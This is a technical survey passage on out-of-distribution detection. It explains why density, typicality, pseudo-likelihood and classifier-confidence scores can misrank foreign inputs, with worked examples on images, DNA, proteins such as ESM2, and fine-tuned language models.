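### How a model learns a density

To fit a generative model, engineers adjust its parameters to maximize the average log-density of the training inputs. The density must integrate to 1 over the whole input space, so raising it around the training inputs lowers it elsewhere. The model's design, rather than the training objective, determines how low the density falls in any particular place without training inputs.

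A Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of normal distributions. Suppose an engineer summarises each enzyme by a single number. Of the training enzymes, 70% cluster around 0 and 30% around 6, and each cluster has a standard deviation of 1. With N(x; m, v) for the normal density with mean m and variance v, the fitted density is

p(x) = 0.7 · N(x; 0, 1) + 0.3 · N(x; 6, 1).

The score −log p(x) is 1.3 at the centre of the large cluster, 2.1 at the centre of the small one and 5.4 at x = 3, halfway between the two centres. An enzyme at x = 3 is closer to the overall average, x = 1.8, than either centre is, but it has the highest of the three scores because few training enzymes lie near it.

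A normalizing flow is an invertible function f, built from neural networks, that maps the training inputs onto a standard normal distribution. The density of an input depends on where f sends it and on how much f stretches the space around it:

log p(x) = log N(f(x); 0, I) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The last term is the log of the factor by which f expands small volumes near x. In one dimension, for example, f(x) = (x − 50)/10 maps an input of 62 to 1.2, where the standard normal density is 0.194. Because f shrinks lengths tenfold, p(62) is 0.194/10 = 0.0194.

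Computing the determinant for an arbitrary function of thousands of numbers would take far too long. Flows such as RealNVP and Glow avoid this with coupling layers. Each layer splits the input in half, copies one half unchanged and feeds it to neural networks, which return a scale and a shift for every number in the other half. The layer can be inverted because the scales and shifts can be recomputed from the copied half, and its log-determinant is the sum of the log-scales. Between layers, the flow shuffles the numbers so that none stays unchanged throughout.

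A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to its training inputs. The trained network also defines a deterministic path, the probability-flow ODE (ordinary differential equation), which carries each input to a point in pure noise. This path works like a normalizing flow with infinitely many small steps, so the log-density of the input is the log-density of the end point plus the log-expansion accumulated along the path. Another score, the diffusion loss, takes less compute. It measures how well the network removes noise from an input, and it approximates a bound on the log-density.

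Autoregressive models take a different approach. They predict each pixel or letter from the ones before it and multiply the probabilities.

### Foreign images with higher densities

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that density could rank whole datasets in the wrong order. They trained Glow on one set of images and calculated densities for another. They reported bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means a higher density.

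| Flow trained on | Test images from the same dataset | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN, house numbers) |

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of just over 1 bit per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per picture. The densities of the house numbers were higher throughout their range, so a few outliers did not cause the gap. A flow trained on celebrity faces (CelebA) also gave house numbers higher densities than faces, and one trained on ImageNet gave higher densities to house numbers and to the small pictures in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet pictures. An autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder, which approximates the density using hidden variables, had the same problem. Averaging the densities from five flows made almost no difference.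 However, a flow trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 pictures lower densities.

Something similar happens with DNA. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained an autoregressive model on sequences from known classes of bacteria and tested it on classes discovered later. The model's log-probability separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.626. The log-probability depended heavily on GC-content, the share of DNA letters that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. A sequence from a new class could get a high log-probability because of its GC-content alone.

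For images, Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the effect to variance. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 pictures but 11 to 21% less variance, depending on the colour channel, so they lie closer to the centre of the CIFAR-10 data. For flows that expand volumes equally everywhere, the researchers derived an approximate formula that predicts a higher average density for house numbers whatever the flow's parameters. The formula doesn't cover the standard version of Glow, but that version and the equal-expansion version both gave house numbers higher densities. Fading the colours of either dataset towards grey also raised its density, and images of a single uniform colour had the highest densities.

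### The densest inputs are not the typical ones

Samples from a one-dimensional normal distribution are most common where the density is highest, but in many dimensions the densest region can contain almost no samples. Suppose 1,000 features describe each enzyme and are independent standard normal variables in the training distribution. The densest point is the origin, which represents an enzyme with the average value for every feature. A sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of its 1,000 squared features, each of which is 1 on average. Samples therefore lie about √1,000 ≈ 31.6 from the origin, nearly all of them between 29.5 and 33.7.

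The log-density is 500 higher at the origin than at a distance of 31.6, which makes the origin about 10²¹⁷ times as dense. Samples still don't land near the origin because there is so little space there. The space at a distance r grows in proportion to r⁹⁹⁹, and up to a distance of about 31.6 this growth outweighs the fall in density. Nearly all the samples fall in a region that information theorists call the typical set.

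Foreign enzymes could have features with the same averages as those of familiar enzymes but a variance of 0.8 instead of 1. They would lie about 28.3 from the origin, and their log-density would be on average 100 higher than that of familiar enzymes. Using low density to flag foreign enzymes would give an AUROC of about 0.0002, meaning that a familiar enzyme would almost always rank as more suspicious than a foreign one.

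Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that the image models fail for this reason. An all-black image had the highest density of any input they tried on their FashionMNIST model, yet they never saw the model generate one. The CIFAR-10 flow likewise never generated anything that looked like a house number.

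### Densities depend on the coordinates

If x is uniform between 0 and 1, its density is 1 throughout that range, and no value is more unusual than any other. One laboratory might record this quantity as x, another as x², and a third as √x. The density in the new coordinates is the old density divided by the slope of the transformation, which is 2x for the square and 1/(2√x) for the root.

| | At x = 0.1 | At x = 0.9 |
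|---|---|---|
| Density of x | 1 | 1 |
| Density of x² | 5 | 0.56 |
| Density of √x | 0.63 | 1.90 |

All three laboratories have the same information, but a density score would rank 0.1 and 0.9 as equally unusual in the first, 0.9 as more unusual in the second, and 0.1 as more unusual in the third.

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that density scores can fail to identify anomalies even if the model matches the true distribution exactly. Under weak assumptions, there are always coordinates in which the data are uniform, so a density score can't rank them. There are also coordinates in which the densities follow any chosen ranking. The paper argues that, given unlimited data, an anomaly detection method should give the same result in any coordinates. Classification does this, because a perfect classifier could learn the same labels from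 an image's pixels or from an encrypted version of them.

Le Lan and Dinh's result rules out a general guarantee that density will detect anomalies, but density may still work well in a particular representation. Engineers don't choose coordinates at random, and a good representation may already contain knowledge about which differences matter. Le Lan and Dinh agree that such knowledge can help, but they want researchers to state it explicitly.

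The argument also applies only to continuous inputs. An amino acid sequence is discrete, so a model can give it an actual probability, which stays the same however one encodes the letters. The problem returns if an engineer fits a density to continuous features computed from the sequences, as in the example with 1,000 features.

### The density that is missing

Bayes' rule shows what an ideal score would have to include. If p(x) is the density under the training distribution, the odds that an input is out-of-distribution are

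P(OOD | x) / P(ID | x) = [p(x | OOD) / p(x)] · [P(OOD) / P(ID)],

where ID stands for in-distribution. Suppose 1% of incoming enzymes are foreign and a new enzyme has a p(x) of 0.001. If its density among foreign enzymes is 0.1, the chance that it is foreign is about 50%. If that density is 0.00001, the chance is about 1 in 10,000. The value of p(x) is the same in both cases, so it can't settle the question alone. The ratio of the two densities also stays the same in any coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both by the same factor.

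Li and colleagues base their case against density scores on this ratio. In their simplest example, the training data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the foreign data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The model is also a normal distribution with variance 1, but its mean μ can vary. Setting μ to 0 reproduces the training distribution exactly but gives an AUROC of only 0.855, because the score rises on both sides of 0 while most foreign inputs lie on one side. Moving μ to −2 makes the model fit much worse but raises the AUROC to 0.921. The AUROC keeps rising as μ goes to minus infinity, though the gain is too small to show in three decimals.

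The bad model has the higher AUROC only because its mean is shifted away from the foreign data. If the foreign data had a mean of −2 instead, the model with μ = −2 would have an AUROC of 0.145, while the exact model would still have 0.855. An exact fit is therefore a reasonable choice when we don't know where foreign inputs will lie.

Even a perfectly estimated density can reflect distinctions that don't matter for the task. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a typical dog breed is 100 times as rare as a typical cat breed, so by density dogs seem 100 times as foreign as cats, although both belong to the training distribution. A model with only two categories, dogs and cats, would detect other species better. But choosing the categories means deciding in advance which differences should count as foreign.

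The same tension appeared in tests on real models. A Gaussian mixture was fitted to the internal features of an image classifier, with one component for each ImageNet class. The fitted covariance, which describes how the features vary together, was then gradually replaced with the identity matrix. As this happened, the mixture fitted new ImageNet images less well but became steadily better at detecting images from other classes.

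Among RealNVP flows of different sizes trained on celebrity faces, those that fitted the faces worst were poor at detecting CIFAR-10 pictures. Detection improved with a better fit up to a point, then declined. This suggests that engineers can't rely on either a good or a bad fit to the training data when choosing a detector.

The paper also tested the Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator trained on ImageNet, with the diffusion loss as the score. It detected wildlife photographs from the iNaturalist dataset as OOD reasonably well but failed badly on images of textures. The network could often accurately remove noise added to the textures, although it had never trained on such images. Exact densities might have given a different result, since the diffusion loss only approximates a bound on the log-density. The failure still shows that better image generation doesn't automatically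 bring better OOD detection.

### Dividing by a background model

If the ratio is what matters, researchers can try to estimate the missing density. Ren and colleagues assume that some positions in an input belong to a background, such as the general mix of letters in DNA, and that the others form meaningful patterns. If the two parts are independent, the input's density is p(background) · p(patterns).

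They then train a second model p₀ on corrupted copies of the training data. For DNA, they swap randomly chosen letters for other letters, typically at 10 to 20% of positions. This destroys many of the patterns but leaves much of the background intact. The score is the log of the ratio between the two models:

log [p(x) / p₀(x)] = log [p / p₀] + log [p(patterns) / p₀(patterns)]

If both models fit the background equally well, the first term on the right is close to zero and only the patterns affect the score. A low score suggests that the input is out-of-distribution.

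Suppose a familiar DNA sequence has a log-probability of −330 under the main model and −345 under the background model. A foreign sequence with a favourable GC-content has log-probabilities of −320 and −322. The main model alone ranks the foreign sequence as more familiar. Subtracting the background log-probability gives log-ratios of 15 for the familiar sequence and 2 for the foreign one, which ranks them correctly.

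On the bacteria, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755, but the foreign sequence still scored as more familiar in about a quarter of pairs. The share of letters to swap needs tuning. Ren and colleagues tuned it on bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 and tested the method on bacteria discovered later. They also show that simulated foreign data can replace real examples for tuning, though someone then has to decide how to simulate it.

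Every such ratio depends on an assumption about what foreign inputs look like. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that replaces the unknown foreign distribution with a stand-in. The background model is one stand-in, and other researchers have used data compression or a model of local patterns. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the ratio is the best possible score if the stand-in matches the true foreign distribution. In the example with means of 0 and 2, the correct log-ratio is 2x − 2, which ranks inputs in the same order as x and gives the maximum AUROC of 0.921.

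A plain density score also implicitly uses a stand-in for the density of foreign inputs, a constant c, because the ratio c/p(x) ranks inputs exactly as −log p(x) does. Using density alone therefore amounts to assuming that foreign inputs are spread evenly over the input space. Images of house numbers don't fit this assumption, since evenly spread pixels would look like random noise. The assumption also explains why the score depends on the choice of coordinates, because inputs spread evenly in x are not spread evenly in x².

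A suitable stand-in can greatly improve detection. For example, Zhang and colleagues compared a language model before and after fine-tuning and detected text from other domains with AUROCs of almost 1.

### Testing for typicality

Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) check whether an input's density is unusually high or unusually low, which doesn't require estimating a second density. They first average −log p(x) over the training data to estimate the distribution's entropy. They then compute the same average for a batch of new inputs and flag the batch if the two averages differ by more than a threshold. To set the threshold, they repeatedly draw batches from familiar data that they held back from training and choose a value that the difference stays below for about 99% of these batches.

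This works very well for the foreign enzymes with a variance of 0.8. Their log-density is about 100 too high, while familiar enzymes vary around their own average with a standard deviation of only 22. Real image datasets overlap much more, so the test needs batches. Averaging over 25 images reduces the random variation to a fifth but leaves any systematic difference between the datasets as it was. With Glow, the test flagged these shares of the foreign batches:

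| Flow trained on | Foreign images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The test flagged at most 2% of familiar batches for any of these flows, so false alarms were rare. But a batch is useful only if all its inputs come from the same source. A laboratory that receives one unknown enzyme at a time has no batch to average over, and the results for batches of two suggest that single inputs are often hard to judge.

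Some out-of-distribution datasets went undetected even in large batches. A flow trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images densities that matched those of the faces almost perfectly, so no density threshold could separate them. An autoregressive model trained on clothing flagged only 1% of batches of 25 letters, while a variational autoencoder trained on the same clothing flagged 99% of pairs of letters. Detection therefore depends on the type of model as well as the data, and an engineer without out-of-distribution examples can't easily tell which model will work.

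Typicality tests also assume that foreign inputs have unusual densities. In the example with 1,000 features, the point where every feature equals 1 lies 31.6 from the origin, so its density is typical. But its features average 1, whereas the average for a sample from the distribution is almost always within 0.1 of zero. The origin would pass a test of the average but fail a test of distance. Li and colleagues use this contrast to argue that the choice of what to test is subjective. Typicality tests depend on the choice of coordinates too. Le Lan and Dinh point out that every input has the same density in coordinates that make the data uniform, so every input passes the test.

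### Held-out protein families

Some of the best recent evidence for density comes from a study of proteins. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs*, Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on three-dimensional structures of proteins bound to small molecules. They left seven groups of proteins, including HIV proteases and estrogen receptors, out of the training data to use as out-of-distribution sets. They also used two sets with milder shifts, an ordinary validation set and the standard benchmark CASF2016, and removed close matches to CASF2016 from the training data.

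Log-densities, calculated along the probability-flow path, mostly agreed with comparisons of how much each set differed from the training data in the shapes of its proteins, the chemistry of its small molecules and the positions in which these molecules bind. They were highest for the training data, slightly lower for the validation set, lower again for CASF2016 and generally lowest for the held-out proteins. They ranked eight of the nine sets correctly and also correlated with the errors of a separate model that predicts binding strength.

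Ranking whole sets is easier than judging single cases, though. The log-densities of foreign and training complexes overlapped considerably, partly because proteins from an unseen family can still bind familiar molecules. The ninth set, which contained simple interactions, had high log-densities even though it was unfamiliar. The same bias towards simple inputs gave plain images their high densities.

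To correct it, Graber and colleagues combined the log-density with 18 measurements of the path that the diffusion model traces from each complex to noise. These paths tend to be direct for familiar complexes and less direct for foreign ones, because the model has learned little about the regions that foreign complexes cross. The combined score separated familiar from foreign complexes much better and also correctly classified the simple set as foreign.

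The protein results are consistent with the image results. Density works best when out-of-distribution inputs are at least as varied and complex as the training data, as CIFAR-10 pictures are for a model trained on house numbers. A density score is therefore a reasonable first check for enzymes from an unseen family when using the melting-temperature ensemble. It would be much less reliable for proteins with simple, repetitive sequences, which could receive a high density without resembling anything in the training data.

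## Pseudo-likelihood: scoring sequences with masked models

Many widely used protein models don't produce an actual probability for an amino acid sequence. Researchers at Meta trained ESM2, a family of protein language models, by hiding some of the amino acids in natural proteins and having the network predict them from the rest. Models trained this way are called masked models. Engineers often estimate how natural a sequence is by computing a masked model's pseudo-likelihood, which resembles a probability but can behave very differently.

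### Hiding one element at a time

A left-to-right language model is an autoregressive model, so by the chain rule of probability, the product of its predictions is the probability of the whole sequence:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

A masked model predicts each element from the elements on both sides, so x₁ and x₂ each help to predict the other. Multiplying the masked predictions doesn't give p(x), because the product counts this dependence twice and the chain rule counts it only once.

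Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, use the product anyway, as a score in its own right. They make one copy of the sequence for each of its L elements, hide a different element in each copy, and record the probability that the model gives the correct one. The pseudo-likelihood is the product of these probabilities:

PL(x) = p(x₁ | all others) · p(x₂ | all others) · … · p(x_L | all others)

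Longer sequences tend to have lower pseudo-likelihoods because the product has more factors. Pseudo-perplexity corrects for this by averaging:

pseudo-perplexity = exp(−(1/L) · log PL(x))

Suppose a model gives the four elements of a sequence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The pseudo-likelihood is their product, 1/64, or about 0.016. The negative logs are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, which average 1.04, so the pseudo-perplexity is exp(1.04) ≈ 2.83. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely elements. The lowest possible value is 1, when the model gives every hidden element a probability of 1. Guessing evenly among the 20 amino acids would give 20.

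Ordinary perplexity uses the same formula with the predictions of a left-to-right model. In an example from Salazar and colleagues, the name "San Francisco" has a perplexity of 77 under GPT-2, a left-to-right model, but a pseudo-perplexity of 1.7 under RoBERTa, a masked model. GPT-2 gave "San" a probability of 0.0004 because no earlier word made it likely, and then gave "Francisco" 0.39. RoBERTa gave "San" 0.99 because "Francisco" was visible, and gave "Francisco" 0.37.

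Salazar and colleagues consider this an advantage. They wanted to rank candidate transcripts and translations by fluency, and a rare but well-formed name shouldn't score lower than a common phrase. But rarity is part of what an OOD score should detect.

Pseudo-likelihood also takes a lot of compute. Scoring an enzyme with 400 amino acids takes 400 passes through the network, whereas a left-to-right model needs one. A single pass with nothing masked isn't equivalent, because the network can use each amino acid to predict itself. *Pseudo-perplexity in One Fell Swoop for Protein Fitness Estimation* (Kantroo, Wagner and Machta, 2024) trains small additional networks to estimate all the masked predictions from one such pass. On 61 sets of laboratory measurements, the estimate ranked protein variants almost as well as the full calculation.

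### Two bits that always match

Suppose a sequence consists of two bits that always match. The sequence 00 occurs 99.9% of the time, and 11 occurs 0.1% of the time. When one bit is visible, a perfect masked model predicts the other with certainty. Both 00 and 11 therefore have a pseudo-likelihood of 1 · 1 = 1, although 00 is 999 times as common.

These values can't be probabilities, since they add up to 2. A perfect left-to-right model gives 00 a probability of 0.999 and 11 a probability of 0.001, so their perplexities are about 1 and 31.6. The masked predictions would be the same if 00 and 11 were equally common, so no formula that uses only these predictions can recover the frequencies. Pseudo-likelihood still detects a mismatch, because it gives 01 a value of 0.

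Pseudo-likelihood measures how well the parts of a sequence predict one another. A high value often indicates that the sequence resembles the training data, because the network learned from that data which parts go together. But sequences from a rare enzyme family can score as high as those from a common one if their amino acids strongly constrain each other.

Language models split rare words that are missing from their vocabulary into pieces, and when one piece is hidden, the visible ones make it easy to guess. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, showed that this inflates the scores of such words. They proposed hiding the target piece along with all later pieces of the same word, so that the first piece has to be predicted from the rest of the sentence alone.

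### Doubled proteins

Repetition makes a protein's amino acids extremely easy to predict from one another. Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025), in *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*, noticed the effect when they scored 76,361 protein domains (distinct parts of proteins) with ESM2. Many of the domains with pseudo-perplexities between 1 and 1.5 contained repeated motifs.

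To test whether repetition caused the low values, they joined each of 1,000 domains to a copy of itself. They hid one amino acid at a time to rule out the faster estimate as the cause. ESM2's pseudo-perplexity fell to about 1, close to the best possible score of 1, in both the 650-million-parameter and 8-million-parameter versions. They then repeated the test with random strings of amino acids. A single random string had a much higher pseudo-perplexity than a natural domain, but doubling it also brought the value down to about 1.

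Other kinds of network responded differently.

| Model | Design | Effect of repetition |
|---|---|---|
| ESM2 | masked transformer | falls to about 1 after one doubling |
| ProGen2-M | left-to-right transformer | falls sharply, but not to 1 |
| CARP | masked convolutional network | falls to about 1 only if the repeated unit is shorter than about 70 amino acids |
| LC-PLM | masked network of the BiMamba-S type | falls gradually, without reaching 1 |

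ProGen2-M has to predict the first copy before the second appears. If the first copy has a perplexity of 16 and the model predicts the second perfectly, the perplexity of the whole sequence is √16 = 4. CARP's perplexity collapsed completely with random units of 20 amino acids, but with units of 100 it declined only gradually as the number of copies rose to four. LC-PLM's didn't collapse even when units of five to nine amino acids were repeated 32 times in a row. Pseudo-likelihood makes the collapse possible, and whether it happens depends on the network's design.

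Kantroo and colleagues then traced how ESM2 fills in a hidden amino acid. In one domain, they hid a tryptophan, a large water-repelling amino acid. ESM2 spread its probability over tryptophan and two similar amino acids when given a single copy of the domain, but predicted tryptophan with near-certainty when a second copy was attached. The uncertainty returned when the researchers also hid the matching tryptophan in the second copy, but not when they hid a different position in that copy. The same pattern held across several thousand domains, which is strong evidence that ESM2 takes its prediction from the matching position in the other copy.

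This look-up can override what the network learned in training. When the researchers replaced the tryptophan in the second copy with lysine, a charged amino acid that fits poorly there, ESM2 confidently predicted lysine for the first copy. Across thousands of domains, its predictions shifted towards whichever amino acid the researchers put in the matching position. The shift was weaker for tryptophan and cysteine, the two rarest amino acids in proteins. This difference didn't appear in random strings, so ESM2's knowledge of natural proteins still had some influence.

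A mutated copy had a much lower pseudo-perplexity next to the original than on its own, even when half of its positions differed. ESM2 could also match two identical stretches of just ten amino acids separated by hundreds of unrelated ones, although it failed to recognise repeated units longer than about 1,000 amino acids. It also found the corresponding positions in pairs of sequences that matched only at every other amino acid. Searching for identical stretches wouldn't be enough to do this, so Kantroo and colleagues compare the ability to an internal sequence alignment.

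Training data also affect which patterns a network can use. RNA molecules often fold back on themselves, pairing one stretch with its reversed complement, which is the same stretch in reverse order with each letter replaced by its pairing partner. In an RNA model with 650 million parameters, adding the reversed complement of a random sequence made the uncertainty collapse, just as an exact copy did. Adding a copy that was only reversed or only complemented had no such effect. Neither pattern has a comparable role in RNA folding, so both were probably far rarer in the training data.

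Many natural proteins contain repeats, so a low pseudo-perplexity doesn't mean that a sequence is artificial. Engineers who use pseudo-perplexity as an OOD score can search for repeats first and score one copy on its own, though this is harder when the copies have diverged. Repetition also made ESM2's internal descriptions of amino acids less informative in the researchers' tests, which could harm a temperature predictor that uses those descriptions as input.

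### Species, mutations and model size

The composition of the training data affects the score even without repeats. According to *Approaching Optimal pH Enzyme Prediction with Large Language Models*, UniProt, a large public protein database, contains twice as many sequences from bacteria as from eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Kantroo and colleagues cite Ding and Steinhardt, who found that protein models gave systematically higher likelihoods to proteins from some species than to their counterparts from others, and traced the difference to imbalances in the training data.

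A protein from a poorly represented species really is unusual relative to ESM2's training data, so this bias is partly justified in an OOD score. But the protein's melting temperature may be no harder to predict, because the melting-temperature ensemble was trained on a different mix of species. An enzyme that is rare in ESM2's training data might have many close relatives in the ensemble's.

In antibodies, the probabilities also reflect how easily mutations arise. Changing one DNA letter can turn an amino acid into some alternatives, but others require two or three changes. In *Separating selection from mutation in antibody language models*, Matsen, Dumm and colleagues (2026) examined AbLang2, a masked antibody model. In one antibody, the median probability was almost 100 times lower for alternatives that require more than one change. The model's scores also predicted measured effects on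 antibody production less well for those alternatives, with a correlation of 0.30 compared with 0.49 for single changes. A low probability can therefore mean that evolution rarely produces a variant, even if the variant works well.

The same proteins can also have very different pseudo-perplexities under different versions of one model. Çelik and Xie (2025), in *Efficient inference, training, and fine-tuning of protein language models*, scored 500 randomly chosen human proteins with ESM2. The average was 12.7 (standard deviation 3.0) for the version with 8 million parameters and 3.6 (standard deviation 3.4) for the version with 15 billion. A value of 8 is about 1.6 standard deviations below average for the small model but 1.3 above average for the large one. An engineer who switches models therefore has to choose a new threshold by scoring familiar proteins with the new model.

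A model with a lower average doesn't necessarily predict the effects of mutations better, either. Çelik and Xie compared ESM2 predictions with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect 94 human proteins. The average rank correlation was highest, at 0.47, for the 650-million-parameter version and fell to 0.44 for the largest. Çelik and Xie suggest that the large models may overestimate the probability of the amino acids that natural proteins contain.

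### Proteins with relabelled amino acids

If pseudo-likelihood measures unfamiliarity, a drop in it should warn of bad predictions. *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling* (Batra and Keluskar, 2026) tests this with a related score for contact predictions, which identify the amino acids that lie close together in a folded protein.

The researchers relabelled the amino acids consistently, for example by turning every alanine into lysine and every lysine into serine. Relabelling a whole family of related proteins this way changes the letters but not the pattern of which positions vary together. Classical statistical methods that predict contacts from this pattern still gave the same contacts, but ESM2 kept an average of only 1.5% of its original contact predictions across nine proteins when all 20 letters changed at random. It kept 66% when amino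 acids changed places only with chemically similar ones, which affected 15 letters.

Batra and Keluskar measured how much each relabelling lowered ESM2's average log-likelihood per amino acid, to see whether unfamiliarity explained the failure. Larger drops were associated with fewer surviving contacts (rank correlation −0.70). The drop alone explained 49% of the variance in the share of contacts that survived. Adding whether the relabelling was random or chemically similar raised this to 62%, so equally unfamiliar sequences could still keep very different shares of their contacts.

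With random relabelling, the log-likelihood stopped falling once about six letters had changed. At that point, an average of 35% of the contacts remained, but this fell to 1.5% when all 20 letters changed. An engineer who relied on the log-likelihood would notice that something was wrong but not how much worse the predictions had become.

The study is a limited test of pseudo-likelihood because Batra and Keluskar calculated the log-likelihood without masking each amino acid in turn, so ESM2 could use the amino acid it was predicting. The nine proteins were also short, and the benefit of chemically similar relabelling nearly vanished for one of them. A protein with a randomly relabelled sequence would probably not keep its original fold, so the surviving share shows how ESM2 computes contacts rather than how accurate it would be on a new natural protein.

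### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

The pseudo-likelihood ESM2 assigns to a sequence is a poor guide to whether the melting-temperature ensemble's training data included similar sequences. The same problem arises with text when developers fine-tune a general language model on a narrower set of documents, because the base model can assign a high probability to text that is very different from those documents.

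Instead of using one model's likelihood, Zhang and colleagues compare the likelihoods from before and after fine-tuning:

score = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

A high score suggests that the text is unlike the fine-tuning data. As with the background model for DNA, dividing largely cancels effects that both models share, such as higher likelihoods for shorter texts.

A likelihood ratio needs a stand-in for foreign inputs, and the base model serves as one. Zhang and colleagues argue that it suits text because foreign inputs are usually still ordinary language, which is a tiny fraction of all possible character strings.

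One test used newsgroup posts as in-distribution data and sentences from film reviews as out-of-distribution data. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.008, which means it ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. The ratio had an AUROC of 1.000. The researchers attribute the reversal to length, because the review sentences were much shorter than the posts and shorter texts tend to have higher likelihoods.

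Detection was harder when the unfamiliar texts were more closely related to the familiar ones. On a dataset of requests to a digital assistant, with some kinds of request left out of fine-tuning, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.821 for likelihood, but its FPR@95 was still 38%. A method that used the 150 labels of the familiar requests reached an AUROC of 0.982.

The ratio works less well when the base model represents the anomalous text poorly. After fine-tuning on legitimate messages only, the ratio detected spam in the Enron email collection with an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.721 for likelihood. On text messages, however, the ratio scored 0.866 and likelihood scored 0.960. Spammers often misspell words to avoid filters, so their messages don't resemble the ordinary language that the base model represents. When the researchers also fine-tuned the base model on spam,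 the ratio detected the spam texts almost perfectly.

Questions to a chatbot are often too short for the ratio to work. Zhang and colleagues therefore had fine-tuned models answer each question and computed the ratio for the answer as well. Asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, a model fine-tuned on mathematics worked out 60% of 50 states and concluded that the answer was 30. An odd answer can reveal that a question was foreign even if its wording doesn't. These are the AUROCs for two fine-tuned models and three sets of foreign questions:

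| Fine-tuned on | Foreign questions | Question alone | Answer alone | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | BoolQ (yes or no) | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | PIQA (everyday physics) | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Law | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Law | BoolQ | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| Law | PIQA | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.005 |

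Scoring the answer given the question worked best for the mathematics model but terribly for the law model. Scoring the answer alone was better than guessing in all six tests, though only modestly so on two of the three sets for the mathematics model. Engineers need some questions from outside their model's domain to find out which version works for it.

### Which training distribution?

An image classifier usually has a single training set, so the meaning of "in-distribution" is clear. A general language model trains first on an enormous range of text and then on narrower material. If the first stage defines the training distribution, almost any coherent text is in-distribution, including questions the model can't answer. If the later material defines it, a recipe is out-of-distribution for a model fine-tuned on contracts, even though the base model may have trained on thousands of recipes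 and the fine-tuned model may still handle one well.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the definition should be reconsidered because fine-tuning has become common. Their ratio treats the fine-tuning data as the training distribution and the base model as a description of everything else. This is sensible for a legal assistant with a narrow job, but less useful for a general assistant, whose fine-tuning data may cover nearly as many subjects as its users ask about.

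An engineer could also adapt the ratio to the melting-temperature ensemble by fine-tuning a copy of ESM2 on the ensemble's training sequences, then dividing the original model's pseudo-likelihood by the copy's. An enzyme family that is common in public databases but absent from the ensemble's training data should score higher than families in that data. For a doubled sequence, both pseudo-likelihoods would be close to 1 if both models recovered the hidden amino acids from the other half of the sequence, so their ratio would reveal little about where the sequence came from. The theory behind likelihood ratios applies to actual probabilities, not pseudo-likelihoods, so the engineer would have to test the score on protein families held out of fine-tuning.

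## Classifier confidence and feature distance used as out-of-distribution scores

Density and pseudo-likelihood scores need a second model that has learned what the inputs look like. Engineers can avoid training one by computing an OOD score from the predictor itself, which in most of this research is a classifier. Output-based scores use the numbers the classifier returns for each class. Feature-based scores use the numbers in its last internal layer, called features, from which it calculates those outputs. Both work on a network that is already trained. But the network learned its outputs and features to tell known classes apart, and Li and colleagues argue that this does not require it to recognise anything else.

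### Scores from the outputs

Four scores are common, where z stands for a classifier's raw numbers, called logits, and p for its softmax probabilities:

- softmax confidence: max p
- entropy: −Σ p log p
- maximum logit: max z
- energy: −log Σ exp(z)

Low confidence, a low maximum logit, high entropy and high energy all count as signs of a foreign input. Suppose a classifier predicts whether an enzyme survives an hour at 60 °C or unfolds, and returns these logits for three enzymes:

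| Logits | Softmax confidence | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 0.88 | 0.53 bits | 2 | −2.1 |
| 12 and 10 | 0.88 | 0.53 bits | 12 | −12.1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 1 | −1.7 |

Softmax confidence and entropy depend only on the gap between the logits, so they are the same for the first two enzymes. The maximum logit and the energy also depend on the overall level of the logits. Familiar inputs often have higher logits, but ordinary training doesn't enforce this, because adding 10 to both logits changes neither the probabilities nor the training penalty.

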